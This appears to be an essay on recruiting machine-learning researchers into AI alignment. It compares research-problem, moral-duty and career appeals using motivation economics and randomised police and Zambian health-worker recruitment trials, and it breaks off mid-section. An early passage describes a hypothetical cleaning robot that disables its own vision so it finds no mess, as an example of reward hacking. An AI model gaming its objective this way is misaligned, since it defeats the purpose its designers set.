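# Recruiting machine-learning researchers to AI alignment: research problem, moral duty or career

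## The three framings and the stages of recruitment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes other work on preventing serious harm from AI. Researchers disagree about how wide that field is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple view that a project counts if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, then argue that this view doesn't fit how many people in the field talk about it. The practical guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) confines the field to long-term risks from artificial general intelligence. Any count of "AI safety researchers" therefore depends on the definition used.

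Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people so that a research field grows. In AI safety it includes online courses, university groups, paid fellowships and careers advice. Much of it targets people who already work in machine learning, the branch of computing in which developers train a system on data instead of writing its rules by hand. *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of a new research team, gives the usual reason: aligning very capable systems is "fundamentally a machine learning problem", so machine-learning experts will be critical to solving it even if they have never worked on alignment.

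The Singularity Institute, the non-profit that published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for young mathematicians and computer scientists. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran it in 2012, explained in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that much of the work would require new mathematics. He also thought young people were more open to radical ideas and less entrenched in "careers and status games". A machine-learning researcher with a good post has more to give up. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars and that safety organisations cannot match them. Field-builders therefore need good arguments and must decide which to present first.

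Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to show different appeals to randomly chosen machine-learning researchers and count who changes field. The recruiting texts are evidence of what recruiters offered, but only weak evidence of who responded or why.

### Three reasons for acting

A framing is the reason a recruiter gives for working on alignment. Under the puzzle framing, alignment is an interesting, unsolved technical problem. Under the duty framing, it is morally urgent because of what happens if nobody solves it. Under the career framing, it is a path to good jobs, pay, publications and standing. One way to identify a text's main framing is to ask what a reader would have to disbelieve for the appeal to fail. For example, someone who thinks talk of human extinction is nonsense would have no reason to respond to an appeal to duty, but could still find the problem absorbing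 or a fellowship attractive.

The best-known text that frames alignment as a research problem, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a research agenda rather than an advertisement. It addresses the machine-learning community and concerns accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. It sets out five problems and illustrates each with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so is faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object before throwing it away (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

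These are good puzzles because the obvious fixes fail in instructive ways. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the present state of the world and its starting state, but this gives the robot a reason to resist all change, including change that other people cause. The designer could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That works until the robot is carrying a heavy box, when doing nothing is dangerous. Another idea is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's possible actions carry about the state the world ends up in. But empowerment doesn't measure how large the effects of those actions are. A robot that can only choose whether to press a button cutting the electricity to a million houses scores at most one bit, while a robot whose every movement somebody is writing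 down scores the maximum even if it affects almost nothing else.

None of this requires an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that a reader could start straight away, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its confidence on noisy or accented speech matches how often it is right.

Amodei and colleagues mentioned danger within this framing, but their argument does not rest on it. They cited the worry about superintelligent agents, said that one need not invoke such extreme scenarios to discuss accidents productively, and returned in their conclusion to "larger accidents", whose risk they thought harder to gauge. Leaving danger out is also not enough to make a research problem interesting. A dull paper on image classifiers that never mentions risk gives nobody a reason to change field.

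The case is harder when a recruiter gives researchers a reason other than his own. Muehlhauser's 2012 plan included listing open problems so that people who did not think AI risk important would at least see "sexy, interesting problems" to work on. One commenter replied that researchers' sense of what is sexy may be closely tied to their sense of what is important. If that is right, some of the puzzle framing's appeal comes from the duty framing, and a recruiter who leaves out the stakes also makes the problems somewhat less interesting.

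The Singularity Institute's call for volunteers, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), is an example of the duty framing at its strongest. In a few lines, the institute argues that it is working to avert human extinction, that very few other people are, and that with numbers that small, it is plausible that "you can tip the balance". Among other things, it seeks people who care about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

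An appeal to duty has to persuade readers that there is something to do and that it falls to them, whereas readers who are only frightened may well do nothing. The call describes no catastrophe, and the only thing its author describes as frightening is how few people are working on the problem. Most of the text is about what a visitor could do there.

Readers pushed back on this point. One commenter asked why the institute could be confident of doing any good, let alone more good than the same resources would do elsewhere. Commenters then discussed a scenario in which the institute raises awareness, governments regulate, everyone grows complacent and a large accident follows, whereas without the institute's work an early "AI Chernobyl" would have prompted effective rules. Another commenter answered that nobody could guarantee success, but that no one else came close to taking responsibility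 for the problem. The duty framing requires much more agreement than the puzzle framing, because the reader must accept that the danger is real, that the work reduces it, that too few others are doing the work, and that their own contribution would add something.

The career framing became prominent later. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at the AI safety research programme MATS, advertised its summer 2026 round on Corpora, an academic mailing list. He wrote that the twelve weeks provide everything a participant needs to "launch your career in AI safety". The offer includes a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 worth of computing, but Dhan gives more space to other benefits. He lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a global network of peers, over 150 papers that participants have co-authored, 7,800 citations to those papers, and the share of alumni now working in the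 field. Young researchers need papers and mentors to get their next post, including one outside AI safety. A test that varies only the salary therefore covers only part of the career framing.

Dhan's message and the 2010 call each mix framings, so the labels describe only their main emphasis. Dhan's message opens with the claim that reducing risks from unaligned AI is among the world's most urgent challenges. The 2010 call talked of extinction, but it also promised amazing people to learn from and addressed readers looking for long-term career paths.

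Some texts emphasize all three framings. The OpenAI announcement of 2023 begins by warning of the possible "disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction" and admitting that nobody has a way to control a system much smarter than people. OpenAI then explains that existing techniques rely on humans supervising AI, which they will not be able to do with systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore plans to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to do alignment work, and commits a fifth of the computing power it has secured so far to the effort, over four years. The announcement ends with vacancies and an invitation to people who have succeeded in machine learning to "make the switch". One sentence near the end combines two of the framings by calling the problem "one of the most important unsolved technical problems of our time".

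Scholars who study the AI safety community from outside think the mixture extends beyond advertisements to the community's culture. In a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, Ahmed and colleagues argued that this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and named career advising, web forums, research and prize competitions among the places where it forms. Whether or not they are right about the whole community, a mixed appeal makes it hard to tell what persuades people. A researcher who joined OpenAI after reading the announcement could have been drawn by the extinction risk, the research plan, the computing power or the job.

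### What a recruiter can truthfully offer

The appeals changed partly because the field grew. 80,000 Hours estimated that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Stephen McAleese reached a similar total in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each from its website. He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These numbers are rough. Critics pointed out that counting people at AI safety organisations misses academics who do similar work under another name. He counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but someone there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. His table also lists Apart Research twice.

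Even so, the field has clearly grown, which weakens the old argument from small numbers. One more volunteer was a noticeable share of the field in 2010 and is a tiny one now. Recruiters now emphasize a different kind of scarcity. Dhan calls the problem "talent-constrained", and 80,000 Hours stresses that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field and that top performers produce far more than their peers. This version of the duty framing is strongest for people who are already very good. The research-problem framing has changed too. The cleaning robot of 2016 was fictional, but by 2023 OpenAI could tell researchers that existing models let them study many of the problems empirically.

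Careers have changed most since 2010, when the Singularity Institute covered a volunteer's flights, room and board. There are now real jobs, but 80,000 Hours reports that some draw hundreds of applicants, and that the small fraction who have what the employer wants tend to get several offers. It also cites an estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of technical staff in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because fellowships are short and his count leaves out many employers. But they suggest that recruiters can more safely promise a career to the strongest applicants than to the typical one.

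### Five stages

An appeal can succeed or fail at five stages. A researcher has to notice that the field exists, become interested, switch into it, stay, and do work that is relevant to the problem. Different things matter at each stage. Whether people notice depends largely on where a message appears and whose name is on it. Switching may mean leaving a supervisor or giving up a salary, and an elegant problem doesn't reduce either loss. Staying depends on what the job is like after the novelty wears off, which no recruiting text can determine.

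The drop between stages can be large. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people according to 80,000 Hours, and nearly 1,000 of them, about one in seven, now work full-time in the field. Some of those people would have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours supposes, for the sake of argument, that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, which would come to nearly 100 careers, or about one for every seventy people reached. Nobody measured the 10%. BlueDot could therefore cite 7,000, 1,000 or 100 people, depending on whether it counts those it reached, those who now work in the field or those who joined because of its courses.

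A text can also do well at one stage of recruitment by doing badly at another. Jeff Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) describes his conversations with machine-learning researchers. Many had never heard of any effort to reduce risks from superintelligence, so recruitment had failed at the notice stage. One had heard plenty, and pointed to a recruiting page that Yudkowsky wrote in 2003 as the work of a crank. In it, Yudkowsky was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", and said that he had written much of the text to scare people away. The page may have worked as a filter for people who were already devoted, but this researcher's dislike extended to everything he or she associated with Yudkowsky, including effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

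That evidence comes from one person and an old page. Still, 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It also thinks people rarely give up on the field after a single bad impression. But most records of recruitment come from people who said yes, and 80,000 Hours admits that those who never get involved are hard to survey.

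The last stage is the easiest to overlook. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizeable literature, while reward hacking and side effects had less. A researcher who had spent years on distributional shift could find the agenda fascinating, cite it, and carry on as before. Describing existing research as safety work without changing what anyone does is called relabelling. In a count of safety papers, that researcher would look like a success at all five stages.

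## What theories of motivation predict

Economists have long studied who takes jobs that serve a cause and why paying people for good deeds sometimes backfires. The models below predict who applies when an employer offers a cause, an interesting task or money, and what those people then do. They are relevant to a recruiter choosing among these appeals, although none was built for AI researchers.

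### Matching people to a mission

An offer affects how hard people work and also who comes forward. Economists call the second effect sorting. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models sorting in organisations such as schools, charities and public agencies, whose staff often care about what the organisation does.

In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e, which costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and earns the worker a bonus, b. A worker who believes in the mission also gets satisfaction, θ, from success and chooses effort e = b + θ. Satisfaction therefore raises effort as much as an equal amount of money would, but the employer pays only for the bonus. If the worker has no good alternative, the employer's best bonus is half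 of π − θ, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 0.5 to the employer. A worker with θ = 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.3, while a more committed worker with θ = 0.3 gets a bonus of only 0.1 and puts in effort of 0.4. Someone comparing organisations could therefore find that the ones paying bigger bonuses get less effort, even though raising any one worker's bonus would make that worker try harder.

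The result changes when the worker has a good alternative job, because the employer then has to match what that job offers, minus θ. AI companies offer machine-learning researchers very good jobs, so a safety organisation can pay them less than those companies do only by as much as they value its mission. If industry pay doubles and the researchers' commitment stays the same, the safety organisation has to raise its offer too.

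Besley and Ghatak define a mission as whatever makes people value a project's success beyond the money. Preventing a catastrophe fits that definition, and so does solving a beautiful problem if the definition is stretched a little. On this reading, the better framing, duty or puzzle, is whichever matches the employer's mission. A researcher who came for elegant problems will get less satisfaction in a team that drops an elegant problem once it stops mattering for safety. The employer can compromise, and in one of Besley and Ghatak's examples the best mission is exactly halfway between the employer's choice and the worker's. But they think compromise is no substitute for agreement at the start. They also expect staff to lose motivation when outside donors push an organisation to change its mission, which is a risk for anyone who funds alignment research and wants to redirect it.

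Two assumptions limit what recruiters can take from this. All workers in the model have the same ability, so it can't predict whether a cause or a career attracts stronger researchers, a question that a randomised trial with health workers in Zambia has since addressed. Employers in the model can also see what each worker cares about, which real recruiters can't, and a well-paid fellowship gives people who don't care about safety a reason to say they do. Low pay might screen some of them out, but it would also exclude committed people who can't afford it.

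### When a reward is bad news

Crowding out occurs when adding pay or status weakens a person's interest or moral motivation. In one experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci had college students work on an interesting puzzle and paid only some of them. In a later free period with no pay for anyone, the students who had never been paid played with the puzzle significantly more and reported more interest in it.

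Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) explains results like this without assuming that money directly spoils enjoyment. In its model, the employer knows how unpleasant a task is, while the worker has only a rough idea. An employer who knows that a task is unpleasant worries that the worker has heard so too, and offers more money to be safe. Workers understand this, so they take a generous offer as a sign that the task is worse than they thought. The money still gets more people to do the task now, but it lowers their opinion of it and makes them less willing to continue once the money stops. Charging people to do a task can have the opposite effect, as when Tom Sawyer made whitewashing a fence seem attractive by having the other boys pay for the chance to do it.

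A reward can reduce motivation by signalling that the task is unattractive or the worker is weak, but only if the person offering it knows something the worker doesn't and is more inclined to pay in those cases. Otherwise a reward can increase motivation. The first condition probably holds for a newcomer to alignment, who knows much less about the work than the recruiter. But machine-learning researchers know that salaries are high because companies compete for staff, so a high salary for alignment work is weak evidence that the work is dull. A large bonus for one neglected topic would be stronger evidence.

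Pay can also change what people choose to work on. Bénabou and Tirole cite earlier psychological work in which subjects who were paid to solve problems typically chose easier ones than subjects who expected no payment. If the same holds in research, a career framing built on paper counts would steer people, at the last stage of recruitment, towards publishable problems and away from the most important ones, even if they remained interested in safety.

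### When a reward spoils a good deed

The duty framing faces a different kind of crowding out, because people who do good usually like others to know they meant it. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models this with three motives: caring about the cause, wanting the reward and wanting a good reputation.

A person contributes an amount a and receives a reward y for each unit contributed. They get v·a from helping, where v is how much they care about the cause, and m·y·a from the reward, where m is how much they value money. They also bear a cost C(a). Observers see a and y but have to guess v and m. The person gains when observers think v is high and loses when they think m is high.

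Without a reward, two people who find contributing equally burdensome and care equally about reputation will contribute different amounts only if one cares more about the cause, so a large contribution is good evidence of a high v. With a reward, a large contribution might come from someone who cares a lot or from someone who likes money. Observers can no longer tell which, so they give the contributor less credit. In the simplest version, where caring and greed are unrelated, observers give a contribution a weight of 1/(1 + y²s²) as evidence of caring, where y is the size of the reward and s measures how widely people differ in greed relative to caring. With s = 1, the weight falls from 1 with no reward to a half when y = 1 and a fifth when y = 2.

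A monetary reward brings in people who want the money and drives out some who were contributing partly for the honour, so total contributions can rise or fall. If people care enough about their reputations, raising the reward reduces contributions over some range, and only very large rewards produce more contributions than no reward.

Bénabou and Tirole point to an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed. Only 30% agreed when offered about $7, but 53% did when they could pass the money to a charity. Among men the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. The women's results fit the model well if women care more about being seen as compassionate, which Bénabou and Tirole assume. But each group had only about forty people if participants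 were split evenly by sex and condition, and giving blood is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) tested the mechanism more directly by varying whether others could see the good deed, and found that money was more likely to backfire when they could.

The model doesn't rule out mentioning salary in an appeal to duty, even though a job is about as public as a good deed gets. Doubts about motive should begin where helping stops costing people money and starts to pay. For a researcher with a valuable alternative, that happens when the safety job pays about as well as the job it replaces. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a much lower salary at a non-profit is still visibly making a sacrifice, so a decent stipend shouldn't raise many doubts. On this account, a well-paid safety post at a leading company is the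 hardest to advertise as a moral duty.

Prestige has a similar weakness. Public praise encourages good deeds, but if some people care much more about praise than others, observers begin to suspect that contributors are showing off. In one version of the model, once publicity is high, its total benefit grows with the cube root of publicity, so making contributions eight times as visible only doubles the benefit. As a field hands out more prizes and titled fellowships, each should therefore do less to encourage contributions.

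The honour of joining also depends on how many others have joined. An admirable act brings the most honour when few people do it, and each newcomer reduces that honour slightly. Once nearly everybody does it, the pressure to join comes from the shame of refusing, which grows as more people take part. Alignment research probably looked rare and admirable in 2010. If so, its growth since then has made joining less of an honour, and the field is still far too small for anyone to feel ashamed of working on something else.

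### What scientists will pay for freedom

The puzzle framing depends on a different literature, about scientists' willingness to accept lower pay for work they like. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received more than one job offer. Stern compared each person's offers with one another, because the best scientists can get both high pay and a lot of freedom, which makes comparing salaries across people misleading.

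Across scientists, salary had almost no relationship with permission to publish, but among offers to the same scientist, jobs that allowed publishing paid around 25% less. Jobs that let scientists continue their own research projects also paid less, though some of that difference came from the type of employer.

The sample was small, with 66 people and 166 offers, of which 123 had usable salary data. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the headline figure depends on roughly a dozen that didn't. The estimate also shrank and became only marginally significant when Stern left out academic jobs.

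Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in what they want from a job. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) asked more than 400 science and engineering PhD students how much they cared about independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research. Those who preferred industry cared less about these and more about salary and resources. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed over 1,900 PhD candidates and found some who were unwilling to give up publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found others who would give it up without compensation.

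In that survey, more able and better-trained scientists also wanted more money to stop publishing. So did people who valued publishing mainly as a way to advance knowledge, compared with those who valued it mainly for their careers. An alignment team that keeps some results secret may therefore find it cheaper to hire people motivated by a career than people motivated by the science, and may have the most trouble hiring the strongest candidates. These were hypothetical choices by life scientists, and machine-learning researchers may value publication differently.

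Some able people will accept lower pay for interesting work, which favors the puzzle framing. But they accept it partly in exchange for the freedom to choose the problem. A recruiter who offers that freedom cannot also insist that the work stay relevant to safety, and one who withdraws it later takes away part of what they accepted lower pay for.

### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most about money. In the sorting model, a committed researcher needs less of it, but the employer still has to compete with industry. In the image model, money can drive away the people the duty framing attracts. Stern's study of biologists suggests that employers could also compete by offering freedom instead of money, but this works best on people who may care least about the employer's particular goal.

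The theories also differ on whether recruiters should combine framings. If researchers have different reasons for joining, a recruiter who gives several reasons should reach more of them. But a clear mission helps people and employers find each other, and a prominent salary can make a moral appeal look insincere. Adding a career appeal to a research-problem appeal is probably safer than adding it to a moral one, since people don't expect someone who enjoys research problems to be selfless. Even then, small payments can backfire in Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model if people dislike looking greedy.

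The models predict the direction of each appeal's effect on particular kinds of people. To rank the appeals, a recruiter would also need to know how many machine-learning researchers there are of each kind.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows what a recruiter would have to measure:

Yield = number approached × share interested × share of those who switch × share who stay × share whose work is relevant

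The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for machine-learning researchers. Suppose a recruiter approaches 1,000 researchers with the puzzle framing. It interests 20% of them, 10% of those switch field, 80% of the switchers stay, and 50% of those who stay do relevant work. The duty framing interests only 5% of another 1,000, but 40% of those switch field, 50% of the switchers stay, and 90% of those who stay do relevant work.

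| Stage | Puzzle framing | Duty framing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interested | 200 | 50 |
| Switched | 20 | 20 |
| Stayed | 16 | 10 |
| Doing relevant work | 8 | 9 |

The puzzle framing attracts much more interest than the duty framing, but each brings in twenty recruits. More of the puzzle recruits stay, yet the duty framing leads to one more person doing relevant work. A programme that stopped counting when people took a job would find no difference between the framings.

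The final ranking is also sensitive to the share of the puzzle group's remaining researchers who do relevant work. If that share were 60% instead of 50%, the yield would be 9.6 and the puzzle framing would rank first. The break-even point is just over 56%. With sixteen people, the ranking could depend on how an assessor classifies one or two research agendas, and researchers disagree about what counts as safety work.

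Yield counts every relevant researcher as equally useful. If the eight from the puzzle group were on average an eighth more productive than the nine from the duty group, the two groups would produce the same amount. The formula also gives irrelevant work a value of zero, though some of it might do harm by advancing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able whether or not it makes them safer. The puzzle group has eight people doing irrelevant work and the duty group has one, so this harm could matter more than the difference in yield. Judging which framing is better therefore requires some measure of what the recruits achieve, as well as a count of those doing relevant work.

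### People's motives can change

The example sorts people by the framing that recruited them, as if their motives would never change. Besley and Ghatak also mostly treat motivation as given, although they mention that employers might shape it by socialising their staff.

Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 paper gives a reason to expect recruits' motives to change. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they partly infer their values from their past behaviour. Someone who took up alignment because the problems were fun may look back after three years and conclude that they must care about the risk. That conclusion is easier to reach if the job involved some sacrifice. If it paid very well, they may conclude, much as an outside observer would, that they did it for the money.

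Motives can also change in the other direction. A person who joined out of worry may become absorbed in a technical question and keep working on it after it stops looking useful, or may start to care about papers and promotion because their colleagues do. Mathematical models of self-image don't predict which of these changes is more common.

Researchers' tastes change. BioTechniques' *The Real Reasons PhDs Are Leaving Academia* describes a survey of 854 PhD students at 39 American universities in 2010 and again in 2013. In 2010, 80% were interested in an academic research career. Three years later, 55% of the students were still interested and 5% had become interested. Inside Higher Ed reports that the other 25% had lost all interest. So about three in ten students had changed their minds. Encouragement doesn't seem to prevent this. *Science PhD Career Preferences* (Sauermann and Roach, 2012)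 found that academic careers became less attractive to students during the PhD even though supervisors strongly encouraged such careers.

Those students were changing their minds about careers, which is different from starting or ceasing to care about a danger. But if motives for alignment work change nearly as much, the reason someone joined will poorly predict what they are doing a few years later, and colleagues and managers may affect the last two shares in the formula more than the original appeal does. In the example, if two of the eight puzzle recruits doing irrelevant work started caring about the risk and changed topic, the puzzle framing would yield ten researchers and the duty framing nine.

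## Randomised recruitment experiments in other occupations

The closest randomised evidence on the effects of these framings comes from American police departments and a rural health service in Zambia. None of it concerns AI researchers. Each employer showed different appeals to randomly chosen people or places and recorded who applied. In Zambia, researchers also tracked the recruits after they started work. The results partly test the predictions about sorting and crowding out.

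### Postcards from the police

*More Than Public Service* (Linos, 2018) describes an experiment with the police department of Chattanooga, Tennessee. The department sent four versions of a postcard to nearly 10,000 young registered voters, inviting them to apply, and sent nothing to about 12,000 others. The service postcard had the headline "Are you ready to serve?" and the impact postcard had "What would it mean to you?" The career postcard presented policing as a long-term career, and the challenge postcard invited people who "thrive in challenging environments".

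These messages nearly match the three framings. The service and impact postcards are close to the duty framing, and the career postcard matches the career framing. The challenge postcard is closest to the research-problem framing, although someone drawn to a challenge may want to test their nerve or fitness and have no interest in hard problems.

The rates below come from the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow*, which covers 21,878 people in Chattanooga and trials in other cities. Applicant numbers are estimates based on approximate group sizes.

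| Postcard | Nearest framing | Share who applied | Applicants (approx.) | Compared with no postcard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | – | 0.21% | 25 | – |
| Service | Duty | 0.32% | 8 | Not significant |
| Impact | Duty | 0.44% | 11 | Significant only at the 10% level |
| Career | Career | 0.56% | 14 | Significant at the 5% level |
| Challenge | Puzzle | 0.60% | 15 | Significant at the 5% level |

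The estimates add up to 73, the total number of applicants given in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*. The Council concludes that people who received the service or impact postcards were no more likely to apply than people who received nothing. That is too strong, because the service group applied at one and a half times the rate of the no-postcard group and the impact group at twice the rate. With only eight or eleven applicants in a group, an experiment can easily miss a real effect of that size.

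The results are also weaker evidence about which message is best than they seem, because the significance tests compare each postcard with no postcard. A recruiter choosing a framing needs to compare the postcards with each other. If the service and challenge postcards worked equally well, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about one time in five. The department sent roughly 2,500 postcards of each kind, but would have needed to send about 9,000 of each to have an 80% chance of telling rates of 0.32% and 0.60% apart.

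The Chattanooga experiment provides decent evidence about interest, one of the five stages of recruitment, but little about what happened after people applied and almost none about whether recruits stayed. In *Nudging Diversity*, a set of slides for a talk, Linos (2021) reports no statistical difference in test scores or drop-out rates, but with 73 applicants the experiment could have detected only a large one. Eight postcard recipients eventually joined the force. Linos's list of unknowns includes how many recruits stay beyond the police academy and how the way they were recruited affects engagement and burnout.

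### Different winners in different cities

Other police departments ran similar trials, and the best message varied from place to place. In South Bend, Indiana, the Behavioral Insights Team tested service, challenge and "identity" postcards on 38,090 voters. The identity postcard referred to officers' lives at home as well as at work, to show that there are many sides to being a police officer. It did best, and its recipients were seven times more likely to complete an application than people who got no postcard. In Tacoma, Washington, a postcard about belonging did best.

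Neither of these fits any of the three framings, because they help readers picture themselves in the job rather than persuade them that it is worthwhile, interesting or well paid. Difficulty picturing oneself in the job may also be an obstacle in AI safety. The researcher who dismissed Yudkowsky's recruiting page as the work of a crank seems to have been put off partly by the kind of person they thought worked on the problem. If so, hearing from a respected colleague who had switched might have done more than a better argument about risk or a more interesting problem.

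The clearest direct comparison between messages comes from a police recruitment experiment in Portland, Oregon. One postcard stated the entry wage of $60,840 plus $5,000 in bonuses, and another had the headline "Your neighborhood. Your police." The neighbourhood postcard produced no applications or completed entrance exams. The pay postcard did significantly better, but its advantage over sending nothing was only marginally significant. The neighbourhood postcard went to areas whose residents were underrepresented in the police, where the slogan may have annoyed people who didn't think of the police as theirs, so its failure is weak evidence against appeals to duty in general.

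The challenge message did badly in a Washington, DC, trial with about 30,000 voters. On average, postcards had no significant effect on applications, but men who got one were almost half as likely to apply. The Behavioral Insights Team attributes this to a postcard that combined the challenge message with a photograph of a male officer. The city's own researchers at The Lab @ DC suspect instead, in *Can postcards increase police applications and hires?*, that a picture of a female officer discouraged men from filling out an interest card, the first step in applying. They warn that too few people responded to be confident. Because the two explanations involve opposite photographs, it would be unwise to conclude much about the message's wording from this trial.

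Messages mattered less among people who were already interested. In Fort Worth, Texas, the police tested emails on people who had filled in an interest card. About 3.4% of those who got no email applied, compared with 3.6% of those who got a service email and 4.0% of those who got a career email. None of these differences was statistically significant. Framing will probably matter less when recruiters write to graduates of an AI safety course than when they write to strangers.

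The trials don't favour the challenge or career message everywhere, but the service message did not come first in any of the five cities that tested a version of it. This is surprising because when the Behavioral Insights Team asked 1,194 serving officers why they had joined, a desire to help people in the community got the highest score. People's reasons for joining a profession may be a poor guide to what would attract those who have not joined, and this may also apply to the reasons AI safety researchers give for their own choices.

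The Behavioral Insights Team offers two explanations. One is that everybody has already heard that the police serve the community, so they stop paying attention to a postcard that repeats it. The other is that the people who care most about service have already applied, so reaching anyone else requires a different message.

These explanations have different implications for machine-learning researchers. If novelty matters, the duty framing should work on researchers who have never seriously considered the risks of AI and fail on those who have heard the argument many times. It could even do better than the other two framings, since companies that hire machine-learning researchers already offer hard problems and good careers. If the committed people have already joined, the duty framing would attract fewer new people, and recruiters should emphasize the research problem or the career. The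 police trials can't distinguish between the two explanations, because policing has used the service message for so long that it is both the most familiar appeal and the one with the fewest receptive people left to recruit.

A Facebook experiment in Los Angeles weakly supports the idea that moral appeals can work when they are less familiar. Among users from neighbourhoods with many black residents, advertisements about driving change within the police got 24% more page views than challenge advertisements. The Behavioral Insights Team calls this evidence suggestive, and page views don't show how many people went on to join the police.

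### Health workers in Zambia

In 2010, the Zambian government created a civil-service post for health workers in remote rural areas. It wanted two workers in each of 167 communities, to replace an informal system run largely by charities and religious groups. Officials hoped a civil-service career would attract skilled people, but worried it would put off those who wanted to help their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this concern in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020).

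The researchers randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, recruitment posters invited people to "gain skills and boost your career", listed promotion to posts such as nurse and clinical officer, and described medical experts as future colleagues. In the other group, the posters invited people to serve their community and described the staff of the local health post as colleagues. The job and the entry requirements were the same, and neither poster mentioned pay.

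To separate the posters' effect on who joined from the effect of career prospects on effort, the government gave all recruits the same information about promotion once they had joined, and trained them together for a year. Ashraf and colleagues checked that this worked by asking recruits to divide fifty beans among cards describing the benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16% of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12%. Nearly two years later, the figures were 16% and 15%. Any lasting difference in performance should therefore come mainly from the kind of people each poster attracted.

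On arrival, both groups rated serving the community as the most important benefit of the job, giving it about 40% of their beans in the career districts and 44% in the others. The experiment therefore did not compare a pure career appeal with a pure appeal to duty. The career poster emphasized promotion in a job that everyone knew helped the community, much as AI safety fellowships advertise mentors and papers alongside the importance of the problem.

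### Talent and concern for others

The career posters attracted academically stronger applicants. Their average score on school-leaving exams was 24.8, compared with 23.3 in the service districts, and they had passed more science subjects. More of them also wanted promotion. The number of applicants per health post did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality, or concern for the community, by combining whether applicants expected to stay in the community with how far they saw its interests as their own. The career applicants scored 2.34 on average and the service applicants 2.51. Officials had feared a difference in this direction, but it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). Ashraf and colleagues state in their summary that career opportunities attract less prosocial applicants, which is more confident than this comparison justifies.

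Ashraf and colleagues claim that the trade-off exists only among less able applicants. In their model, able people have better alternatives, so they apply for a job like this only if they care a lot about what it achieves.

Suppose that helping the community is worth between 0 and 8 to different people, and that a very able person has an alternative worth 10 while a less able person has one worth 4. If the job offers only the satisfaction of helping, no very able people apply, and less able people apply if they value helping at more than 4. If the job also offers career prospects worth 3, those thresholds fall to 7 for very able people and 1 for less able people. The career prospects therefore attract very able people who care a great deal about helping, along with less able people who may care very little.

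The Zambian data fit this pattern. Among the applicants with the best exam scores in each community, the two groups cared roughly equally, while among lower-ranked applicants the career group cared less. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the groups cared equally at every level of ability. The model is plausible, but these data don't establish it.

Changes in the applicant pool mattered less because local panels chose mostly able people. Those hired in the career districts averaged 27.2 on the exam, compared with 25.6 elsewhere, and both groups scored 2.55 for prosociality. If the panels had chosen at random, the career recruits would typically have scored slightly lower on prosociality than the others. This suggests that a selective fellowship can advertise career benefits more safely than a programme that takes almost anyone, provided the selectors can recognise ability.

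### Performance on the job

Over 18 months, the career recruits each made about 94 more household visits than the service recruits, who averaged 319. This 29% increase is statistically significant. The career recruits also organised nearly twice as many community meetings, although both groups reported working similar hours. Recruits reported their own visits by text message and could have exaggerated, but the reports matched clinic records and a survey of households reasonably well.

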